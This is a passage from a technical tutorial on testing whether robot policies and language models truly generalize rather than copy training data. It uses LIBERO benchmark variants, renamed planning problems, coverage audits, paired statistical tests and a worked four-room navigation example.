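The policy solved two of the 20 trials between A and C. Suppose the goal-blind baseline failed on both. These two are then the only successes that neither baseline explains, because the retrieval baseline accounts for the other four of the six uncovered successes that seemed to need the goal. Those four show that a lookup can also respond to a goal. The team should check which doors the robot used in the two unexplained trials and repeat them with small changes to the start, since two successes in 20 could be luck.

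The team uses its ten trials from A to B to test whether the policy needs near-duplicates on familiar routes. The audit finds 60 recordings that cover at least one of these trials. The team trains five new policies without those 60 recordings, and five more without 60 other recordings chosen at random from the same two rooms. The policies trained without the nearest recordings succeed in 41 of 50 runs, and those trained without the random ones succeed in 48.

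The near-duplicates helped a little, but the policy could usually reach the same spots in B without them. This supports a claim about new spots in familiar rooms but not one about new routes, because the 340 recordings left in A and B still show the robot going through the same door.

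## Testing models whose training data cannot be searched

Coverage audits and deletion tests require access to the training data, which testers of large models often don't have. *VELA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model trained on about 20,000 hours of public recordings and about 20,000 hours of private ones. At ten images a second, the private half would hold 720 million images. A fast search could handle that many, but outsiders can't run one without access to the recordings. They can't search the training text of the leading language models either, because the developers don't publish it.

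A partial audit may still be possible. Many robot models go through broad pre-training and then fine-tuning, a shorter stage on recordings of particular tasks. If the fine-tuning recordings are public, a search can show that they cover a trial, but finding no match doesn't show that the trial is new, because the pre-training data may contain one.

A tester who cannot search the training data has to infer coverage from behaviour, usually by changing a familiar task so that the old solution fails. If the model carries out the old solution anyway, it is probably copying. Success is harder to interpret, because the training data may also contain a solution to the changed task.

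### A benchmark that repeats its training tasks

LIBERO is a set of 40 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Researchers use it to test vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Most of these models first train on demonstrations of the same tasks. The standard test runs each task 50 times, for 2,000 trials.

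Scores on LIBERO have almost reached the maximum. *GeoMem-VLA* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 98.9% for its own model, compared with 76.5% for OpenVLA, an earlier open model. Three of LIBERO's four task groups are now at 99.6% or above.

These scores are weak evidence of generalization because the trials closely match the demonstrations. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the instruction, scene, objects and success condition stay the same, and only the objects' starting positions change, by amounts too small to notice. *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a scene usually has only one or a few tasks, and that demonstrations of a task follow nearly the same movements. A model could often recognize the scene and repeat the associated movement without using the instruction.

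### Moving the objects and replacing the goal

Two modified versions of LIBERO appeared in October 2025. *LIBERO-PRO* changes the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task, or the surroundings. Its first tests covered OpenVLA and two models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and the newer π0.5.

The models failed when the target object was moved a small distance. Success rates for OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once the object had moved more than 0.2 units, and π0.5's dropped to zero at about 0.4. The arm often reached for the object's old location.

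Zhou and colleagues also removed the salad dressing, and the robot still grasped at the place where it usually stood. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. It also fetched the dressing when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. Fetching the dressing in that case is weaker evidence of copying because, unlike grasping at an empty spot, it may be a reasonable guess when the instruction makes no sense.

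They also asked a model to join two tasks. It could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on separately, but it failed when given one instruction to do both in order. This test resembles the trips with one join in the four-room building. It may also be an open test, because recordings of someone turning on the stove might never show a bowl already on it.

In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei, Wang and colleagues apply seven kinds of change to the 40 tasks, for a final set of 10,030 variants. They began with 14,000 candidates and removed those that all or most of their test models could solve, so a score on the final set understates how well a model performs under a randomly chosen change.

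Rewording the instruction lowered most models' scores surprisingly little. To find out why, Fei and colleagues first deleted the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still did about as well on tasks that differ mainly in which object to fetch, so it hadn't needed the instruction for them. It did much worse only on the longest tasks.

They then ran a version of the goal-swap test, keeping the scene the same but changing the instruction and the success condition to name a different object in it. Success fell almost to zero, and the models usually pursued the original target. For example, a robot told to fetch the butter picked up the alphabet soup, while in another scene a robot told to fetch the tomato sauce picked up the butter. Butter and soup had both been targets in training, each in its own scene. The models had learned both movements but chose between them based on the scene rather than the instruction.

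Goal replacement is especially informative because the images stay familiar, so a strange camera angle can't explain a failure. If the model carries out the old task instead, its perception and control are still good enough for that task.

### Newer models on *LIBERO-PRO*

Robot models released in 2026 still perform unevenly on these tests. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports an average of 51.1% on *LIBERO-PRO* for its model, close to π0.5's 53.4%. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, report 62.1% for a different kind of model. They started with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that reasons in text, and trained it by trial and error on the original LIBERO tasks, without demonstrations. None of the three models trained on the changed tasks of *LIBERO-PRO*.

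The table gives success rates in percent. The last column averages the two milder changes, which reword the instruction or alter the objects' appearance.

| Model | New task in a familiar scene | Object positions swapped | Milder changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.75 | 20.8 | 96 |
| HABILIS Brain 0 | 21.5 | 18.1 | 82 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 57.4 | 57.5 | 67 |

The first two models differ greatly in a way their averages don't show. π0.5 almost never does the new task, but it scores 96% when its old movement still works, about the same as its 96.9% on the original LIBERO. Qwen3.8-27B scores only 74.4% on the original tasks but keeps most of that score when the task or the positions change.

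Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from reasoning about the task rather than imitating demonstrations. Their model writes out its reasoning before each movement, and when they limited that reasoning, its success on the original LIBERO fell from 74.4% to 21.9%. A simple lookup of stored movements shouldn't need so much computation. But the model may use much of its reasoning to locate objects in the images, so the drop doesn't prove that it plans a sequence of actions.

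The comparison also changes several things at once. Qwen3.8-27B only chooses the next position of the robot's hand, and a separate controller moves it there. Tang and colleagues took the π0.5 scores from earlier work instead of running both models themselves. Qwen3.8-27B's training data may also include material about LIBERO. The model solved only 1.6% of the tasks before the extra training, so it probably had no ready-made solutions, but pre-training could still have made the tasks easier to learn.

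The result on LIBERO's group of long tasks is better controlled. The model's score on them rose from 0.4% to 39.0% before it had practised any of them, so practice on the shorter tasks transferred to longer ones. Tang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra, a leading proprietary model, which scored 80.6% on the original LIBERO. They give no *LIBERO-PRO* result for it, and the original tasks can't show whether it would follow a replaced goal.

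### When training on changed tasks restores coverage

A good score on a changed task is weaker evidence of generalization if the model was trained on similar changes. For example, Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 extra recordings. They made these by replaying the actions from the original LIBERO demonstrations in altered scenes and keeping the replays that succeeded. The altered scenes differed from the test scenes, but sometimes only slightly. Camera angles, for instance, were 5 degrees away from those in the test.

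| Change in the test | Success before, % | Success after, % | Included in the extra recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position or angle | 55.6 | 92.8 | Yes |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 | No |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0 | 85.8 | Yes |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 | Yes |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 | Yes |
| Image noise | 78.6 | 89.3 | Yes |
| Object layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | Extra objects, but no moved targets |
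| All | 67.9 | 79.5 | |

Training on new camera angles produced the largest gain. The success rate from a new starting pose, which the extra recordings left out, rose from 21.7% to 30.3% but was still by far the lowest. Every extra recording repeats old actions, so this training could teach the model to recognize a familiar situation in an unfamiliar picture but gave it no examples of new movements. Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of the data.

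A ranking of *LIBERO-Plus* scores is therefore misleading unless it says what each model trained on. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for ABot-M0, almost the same as the 79.5% in the table. But ABot-M0 trained only on the original LIBERO, where it scored 96.8%, so the two totals support different claims about unfamiliar conditions. For its *LIBERO-Plus* test, *FAVR* (2026) used a version of its model trained on 14,347 changed demonstrations. That may be a sensible way to build a dependable robot, but the scores can't show how the model would do without that training.

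Training only on the original tasks doesn't rule out retrieval either. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 77.3% for a model trained this way. The model stores pieces of its internal computation from successful training runs, then retrieves and adjusts them during a test, which raised its score by 4.1 percentage points. Retrieval can thus help a model do well under many of these changes, provided that the model adjusts what it retrieves.

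### Harder tests and broader training data

*LIBERO-X* changes both the test and the training data. Its new training set has 2,520 human-controlled demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 scenes, an average of six tasks per scene. Since one scene goes with several tasks, a model has more reason to use the instruction. The test adds one kind of difficulty at a time:

1. Objects move slightly.
2. Objects move farther.
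3. Objects change their relative positions, and irrelevant objects appear.
4. Colours, textures and sizes change, and some targets are unfamiliar.
5. The instruction uses different wording for the same task.

Each level keeps the changes from the levels before it. This table gives the success rates, in percent, from Li and colleagues, who fine-tuned their model, Vela, using the benchmark's official procedure.

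| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 29.0 | 17.6 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| π0.5 | 65.2 | 53.2 | 36.0 | 24.1 | 18.0 |
| π0.5 with Vela's way of representing movement | 66.1 | 53.5 | 40.7 | 27.3 | 22.5 |
| Vela | 67.2 | 55.9 | 44.9 | 31.5 | 27.1 |

For π0.5, the largest drop comes at level 3, when the objects trade places. Broader training data haven't made that kind of change easy.

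The third row helps separate two explanations for Vela's advantage. Vela represents movements as smooth curves, but it also trained on the 20,000 private hours, which could include scenes like those in the test. The π0.5 model in the third row uses the same curves without Vela's pre-training. It gains 2.7 points on average, while Vela gains 6.0, so the curves probably account for part of the advantage. The rest could come from skills Vela learned in pre-training or from coverage in its private data, and only searching those data could distinguish the two.

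A score at level 5 can also reflect several problems together. Fei and colleagues combined changes in pairs and found that success was consistently lower than it would be if the changes acted independently. OpenVLA-OFT, for instance, scored 97.1% on the original tasks, 59.7% with a moved camera and 76.7% with noisy images, so the estimate for both changes together is about 59.7 × 76.7 / 97.1 ≈ 47%. Failures at level 5 are therefore not all due to the new wording, and testers should compare the same task at adjacent levels.

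### Failures of perception

A changed test may stop a model from seeing the task properly, so failure doesn't always mean the model was replaying a training demonstration. This is clearest when only the camera moves, because the objects and the correct movement stay the same. Under the camera changes in *LIBERO-Plus*, OpenVLA-OFT scored 56.4% with a wrist camera, while a version without one scored 10.4%.

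Some later tests study such failures directly. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) changes the robot's hardware setup, and moving the camera lowered π0.5's score from 98.4% to 75.2% on one group of tasks. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) changes only what the robot sees, for instance by giving it outdated images. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faults in vision, language, body sensing, movement and the environment. It found that seven models with high scores on ordinary tests failed in different ways.

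A tester can distinguish a perceptual failure from a copied solution by looking at where the robot goes. A robot that heads for the object's old location is probably relying on a stored position. If the robot instead hovers near the right object and misses, it may be misjudging the distance. If the model accepts coordinates as input, the tester can also supply the object's true position and see whether the robot then succeeds.

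### Renaming a planning problem

A tester can disguise a problem more thoroughly for a language model, because changing every word need not change the solution. In Blocksworld, a standard example, the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Many textbooks and websites contain solved Blocksworld problems. PlanBench, a collection of planning tests for language models, therefore includes Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but unrelated names. For example, picking up a block becomes "attack" and putting it down becomes "succumb". Each solution to the original problem still works after the same substitutions.

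In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the renamed ones, and 37.3% when the names were random strings. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that GPT-5 solved about as many ordinary planning tasks as a strong conventional planner. Renaming everything lowered the scores of all the models tested, but the drops were smaller than those reported for earlier models.

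A drop in score after renaming has at least two possible explanations. The model may have relied on familiar examples, or the new names may have made the rules harder to follow. The choice of names does affect scores, since o1-preview scored differently with misleading words than with random strings on similar underlying problems. A tester can check whether the model understands the renamed rules by asking simple questions, such as whether a certain action is currently allowed. If the model answers these correctly but can't produce a plan, trouble understanding the names is a less likely explanation.

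Success on Mystery Blocksworld is also ambiguous, because a capable model might recognize Blocksworld under the new names, translate the problem back and recall a familiar solution. Mystery Blocksworld has been public for years, so a newer model may also have trained on it. Fresh random names avoid that overlap, but a model could still recognize the problem's structure.

### Generating new maps and graphs

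A tester can also change the structure by writing a program that generates random maps, then describing each map in text and asking the model for a route. With 12 rooms there are 66 possible doors, which gives 2⁶⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁹, possible maps, so the training text is extremely unlikely to contain an exact copy.

The routes may still be easy to find. If the start and goal are two doors apart, the model only has to find a room that appears beside both. A program that lists the doors in the order of the solution reveals the answer. The tester should shuffle the list, include dead ends and remove trials that a simple rule can solve, such as always taking the first unused door. Varying the route length separately from the number of rooms also helps, because a long description tests the model's ability to keep track of details.

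A model that passes may have learned a standard search method from its training text. It would then have recalled the method but computed the route, which is enough to support a claim about new routes. The model's written reasoning may show the search, but a program still has to check every step of the final answer.

### Using tasks written after the training cutoff

Evaluators can also use problems published after the model's training data ends. This excludes exact copies if the cutoff date is right and the model can't look up answers online. The date should cover fine-tuning as well as pre-training, and it has to come from the developer.

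LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems from contests, records when each problem appeared, so a tester can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. A drop may mean that the model had seen the older problems in training, but the later problems could also be harder. A second model with a later cutoff helps separate these explanations. Suppose the first model falls from 80% on old problems to 60% on new ones, while the second, which could have trained on both sets, falls from 82% to 78%. The new problems then seem to be about 4 points harder, and the other 16 points of the first model's drop may reflect the advantage of having seen the older problems.

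Problems that were new when a benchmark was released can also end up in the training data of later models. Tang and colleagues report a score of 88.4 on LiveCodeBench for their robot model, to show that its training hadn't damaged its other abilities. The score can be compared with the same model's score before that training, but it is evidence of how the model handles new problems only if the problems are newer than the base model's data.

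A newly published problem may not require a new method. Contest authors reuse familiar tricks, and a route problem set in an airport may have the same graph as an old one set in a railway station. Someone who knows the field can group new problems by the method they require and report results separately for those that need unfamiliar methods.

### Searching open training text

The developers of a few language models publish the training text, so it can be searched directly. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built *Infini-gram*, which can count how often a phrase of any length occurs in trillions of words. It keeps an index of every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow. Each step of a search halves the list of remaining positions, so finding a phrase among a trillion positions takes about 40 steps.

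Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) used this index in *OLMoTrace*, a tool that takes an answer from OLMo, an open family of language models, and finds long passages in the answer that also occur word for word in the training data. A tester could run a model's plan through the tool and read the matching documents.

An exact match can be meaningless when the plan is short. There are only 64 possible sequences of three moves in four directions, so almost any of them will occur somewhere in a large collection of text. A missing match is also hard to interpret, since a document may give the same route with different room names or in a diagram. Testers should search for the problem as well as the answer, and try several wordings. For small maps, they can also extract the connections between rooms from each document and compare the resulting graphs without the room names.

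### A licensed model in the four rooms

Suppose the four-room team now licenses a large robot model and fine-tunes it on the original 1,000 recordings. The model solves 45 of the 60 uncovered trials, compared with 24 for the old policy. The team's own recordings don't cover these trials, but the developer's private data may include a building with four rooms in a ring.

The team first runs the model as it was before fine-tuning. The model solves 3 of the 60 trials, so pre-training alone didn't supply many complete solutions. Pre-training may still have supplied useful parts of solutions, such as a tendency to walk through the door nearest to the goal.

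The model can read floor plans, so the team tests it on 60 random six-room buildings, excluding any in which that habit would lead to the goal. In each building, the model attempts one short trip between neighbouring rooms and one long trip through four rooms. It completes 57 of the short trips, or 95%, so it can usually read the plan and walk through a door. If the three crossings on a long trip succeeded independently at the same rate, the model would complete about 0.95³ = 86% of the long trips, but it completes 33, or 55%.

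## Deciding what the results support

The licensed model's 33 successes in 60 long trips could easily have been 27 or 39 with a different set of buildings. A tester therefore has to estimate how far chance could have moved the score before deciding which claims it supports.

### Fixing the rules first

Before running the policy, the tester should write down the success criterion, the coverage tolerance, the list of trials and the main comparison. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, describes a protocol by Kress-Gazit and colleagues with further precautions. Under this protocol, someone who did not write the success criteria scores the runs, and the evaluators alternate between the policies within one session without knowing which is which.

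The tester should also set the number of trials in advance, because a team that keeps adding trials until its policy leads will sometimes get that lead by luck. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) offers a statistical test that lets a team stop early without this problem, and the test needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard methods. Scoring partial progress also distinguished policies faster than scoring only success or failure. In a test of new routes, a partial score could count completed joins, but the baselines need the same scoring because they complete some joins too.

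### Splitting the score and matching the difficulty

The main table should separate covered from uncovered trials and group the uncovered ones by the number of joins they need. Trips with more joins are usually longer, so length alone could explain a low score on them. To check this, the tester can run familiar trips with the same length, number of turns and time limit.

The four-room team has no familiar trips that long, but it can train a new policy on the uncovered trips. Suppose it copies its dataset and replaces 100 recordings with complete trips that cover all 60 uncovered trials. If the new policy solves 54 of the 60, the trips aren't too hard for this kind of policy, and most of the original policy's failures came from the missing connections.

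The tester should also compare how far each method falls from familiar to new trips. The original policy drops from 96% to 40% and the retrieval baseline from 94% to 35%, so the two drops differ by only 3 percentage points. That difference is the relevant number, because testing each drop separately for statistical significance wouldn't show whether one is larger. *Interaction effect*, a guide to such comparisons, explains that a non-significant result is not evidence that nothing changed.

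### Comparing methods on identical trials

Every method should attempt the same trials, so that easy and hard trials affect them all equally. The four-room policy and its retrieval baseline had different outcomes on seven uncovered trials, and the policy succeeded on five of them.

McNemar's test uses only the seven disagreements. If the methods were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any one of them. The probability of a split at least as uneven as five to two, in either direction, is

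$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{7}{0}+\binom{7}{1}+\binom{7}{2}}{2^7} = \frac{58}{128} \approx 0.45$$

The 23% given earlier counted only splits in the policy's favour. Counting equally uneven splits in either direction gives 0.45. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found this exact test too cautious. With a 5% limit on false positives, it produced them only about 2% of the time on average. They recommend subtracting the probability of the observed split, which gives 0.45 − 21/128 ≈ 0.29, still weak evidence of a difference.

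An interval is more informative because it shows how large the difference might be. The policy leads by 5 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from −4 to 14. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would widen the interval to between −12 and 22. Both intervals use a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against for fewer than a few hundred data points, so their endpoints are rough.

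For a single success rate, the Wilson interval works better with small samples. With k successes in n trials, a success rate of p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96, its endpoints are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The policy's 24 successes in 60 trials give an interval from 29% to 53%. Even ten successes in ten trials give an interval from 72% to 100%, according to the table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026).

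Detecting small differences takes many trials. *Physical AI* (2026) estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. Comparing policies on matched trials reduces the number needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives a figure of 57 matched pairs for detecting a 20-point difference, although the number depends on how often the policies disagree. If the policy and the retrieval baseline kept disagreeing at their current rate, the team would need about 360 matched trials for an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point lead.

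### Counting independent trials

These calculations assume that trials are independent, but trials on the same map or between the same rooms often succeed or fail together. If the policy has learned to leave B by the wrong door when its goal is C, it will probably fail all ten trials from B to C.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on language-model tests. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large once he allowed for the grouping. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for how many times more trials a grouped test needs:

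$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here m is the average number of trials per group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. The 60 uncovered trials form six groups of ten, one for each ordered pair of rooms. If ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be 3.7, and the 60 trials would provide about as much information as 16 independent ones. The interval for the policy's success rate would widen from 29–53% to about 20–63%.

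Repeating the same trials removes only part of the variance in a result. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, unlimited repeats would remove two-thirds of the variance, and the rest comes from the choice of questions. Likewise, a thousand runs on *OGBench*'s five start–goal pairs still test only five pairs.

The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results, can account for grouping if it resamples whole groups. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) ran each policy three times from each of LIBERO's 2,000 starting scenes. It resampled scenes rather than single runs and kept every policy's results for a scene together. The new method's failure rate was 0.47 points below the baseline's, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.82. Resampling whole tasks instead widened the interval to 0.07–0.98.

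The tester should sample the units that the claim generalizes over, so a claim about new maps requires sampling whole maps. A simpler method is to average the results within each unit and analyse the averages, as *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* recommends for biology. The four-room team tested its original policy in only one building, so it can't use either method to estimate how the policy would do in another.

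### Repeating the training

One training run is enough for a claim about one finished network, but a claim about a training method needs several runs with different random seeds, since some runs may turn out much worse than others. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which about 5% of runs fail badly, so a set of ten runs would include no failures about 60% of the time. They also suggest giving the environment its own seed, so that the methods being compared face the same starting conditions.

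Researchers disagree about how many runs are enough. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then checked how well bootstrap intervals would have worked with fewer runs. The intervals worked well from about ten runs per game but were too narrow with three. *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) concludes that such intervals need at least 100 seeds for each algorithm and environment. The figure of ten comes from pooling results across 26 games, so a team with one building has little reason to rely on it.

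Suppose the four-room team trains four more policies on its original data, and they solve 17, 20, 22 and 27 of the 60 uncovered trials. With the first policy's 24, the average is 22. A t-interval for that average, which allows for the small number of runs but assumes roughly normal scores, goes from about 17 to 27. The retrieval baseline, which has no training to repeat, scored 21, near the middle of the interval. The interval reflects variation between training runs on these 60 trials but not the uncertainty from choosing those trials.

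### The final four-room results

The table gives the number of successes for each method, using the first trained policy, with Wilson intervals in brackets. The intervals do not account for grouping, so they are probably too narrow. The last column is the control trained on complete trips.

| Trials | Policy | Retrieval | Goal-blind | Trained on complete trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered (100) | 96 (90–98%) | 94 (88–97%) | Not run | Not run |
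| Uncovered (60) | 24 (29–53%) | 21 (24–48%) | 18 (20–43%) | 54 (80–95%) |
| – one join (40) | 22 (40–69%) | 21 (37–67%) | 18 (31–60%) | 37 (80–97%) |
| – two joins (20) | 2 (3–30%) | 0 (0–16%) | 0 (0–16%) | 17 (64–95%) |

The team's headline success rate of 75% doesn't support its claim that the policy generalizes to new goals, if generalizing means finding new routes, because 96 of the 120 successes were on covered trials. The policy reaches new spots when a recording already connects the start and goal, and it completes about half the trips that need one join. The retrieval baseline does nearly as well on both kinds of trip.

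The six extra successes over the goal-blind policy are some evidence that the policy uses its goal (exact McNemar p ≈ 0.03). The difference of two successes between A and C is too small to support a claim.

### From results to claims

This table assumes that the intervals are narrow enough to establish the pattern in the first column.

| Pattern of results | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
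| High on covered trials, low on uncovered ones | The policy handles small variations on recorded trips |
| Uncovered success no higher than the goal-blind baseline's | The policy can make some unrecorded trips, perhaps without using its goal |
| Above the goal-blind baseline, level with retrieval | The policy uses its goal, but a lookup would do as well |
| Above both baselines, but only with one join | The policy can switch once between recordings |
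| High with every number of joins tested, and survives every control | The policy recombines recordings to reach new goals, up to that number of joins |
| High in closed tests, low only in open tests | The policy recombines recordings within familiar states. The open tests don't show why it fails |
| Also high after the old route stops working, with no detour in the data | The policy adapts its route to that kind of change |
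| Low even when trained on complete trips | None about recombination, because the trips may be too hard |

A wide interval often leaves several rows possible. Partly for this reason, Agarwal and colleagues advise against sorting results into "significant" and "not significant". A difference that isn't significant may still be real, and a trivial difference will become significant with enough data.

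### What success and failure leave open

Even the strongest pattern in the table doesn't show that a policy searched for its route during the test. The DQN agent of Bortkiewicz and colleagues solved nearly all the diagonal one-box tasks by choosing actions according to values it had learned in training, without trying out sequences of future moves.

The same could happen in the four rooms. Suppose training gives each room a number for how many recorded doors lie between it and C: three for A, two for B and one for D. An agent that always enters the neighbouring room with the lower number will go from A through B and D to C, even if nobody recorded that trip. Training has already linked the rooms, so the agent only compares numbers during the test. An agent could also follow a simpler rule and go round the ring, leaving each room by the door it didn't come in through, until it reaches the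 goal.

Although the first agent's training could reasonably be called a kind of planning, its behaviour would differ from search if someone locked the door between B and D and its learned numbers stayed the same. The agent would keep heading for the locked door, while a program that searched an up-to-date map would go straight from A to C. Going straight to C still would not prove search, because a network that receives a list of locked doors could have learned different numbers for each list. To claim search, a paper needs evidence about how the system computes its actions, such as a planning step in its code or experiments on the network's internal activity.

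A failed trial doesn't show that planning is absent either. The same DQN agent scored zero with four boxes, where it often reached unfamiliar arrangements. A system can also search correctly but use a map that leaves out a door. Even 20 failures in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%.

### What a paper should disclose

Readers often can't check a claimed improvement from the average scores alone. Jiang and colleagues could establish statistical significance for only 19.8% of the record scores claimed on LIBERO. They ask benchmarks with fixed test sets to require the result of every trial, so that anyone can run a paired comparison. For a claim about new goals or routes, a paper should disclose:

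- the kind of novelty it claims and whether the test is closed or open;
- all the training data, including any pre-training, and how training chose or changed the goals;
- the distance measure, the tolerance, and how the tester set it;
- success on covered and uncovered trials, and by number of joins;
- results for the retrieval and goal-blind baselines and the matched familiar trips, on identical trials where possible;
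- the outcome of every trial for every method, with its map, start, goal and seed;
- the number of training runs, including failed ones, and the rule for choosing which version to test;
- how the intervals treat trials that share a map, a start–goal pair or a trained network;
- which choices the team made after seeing results.
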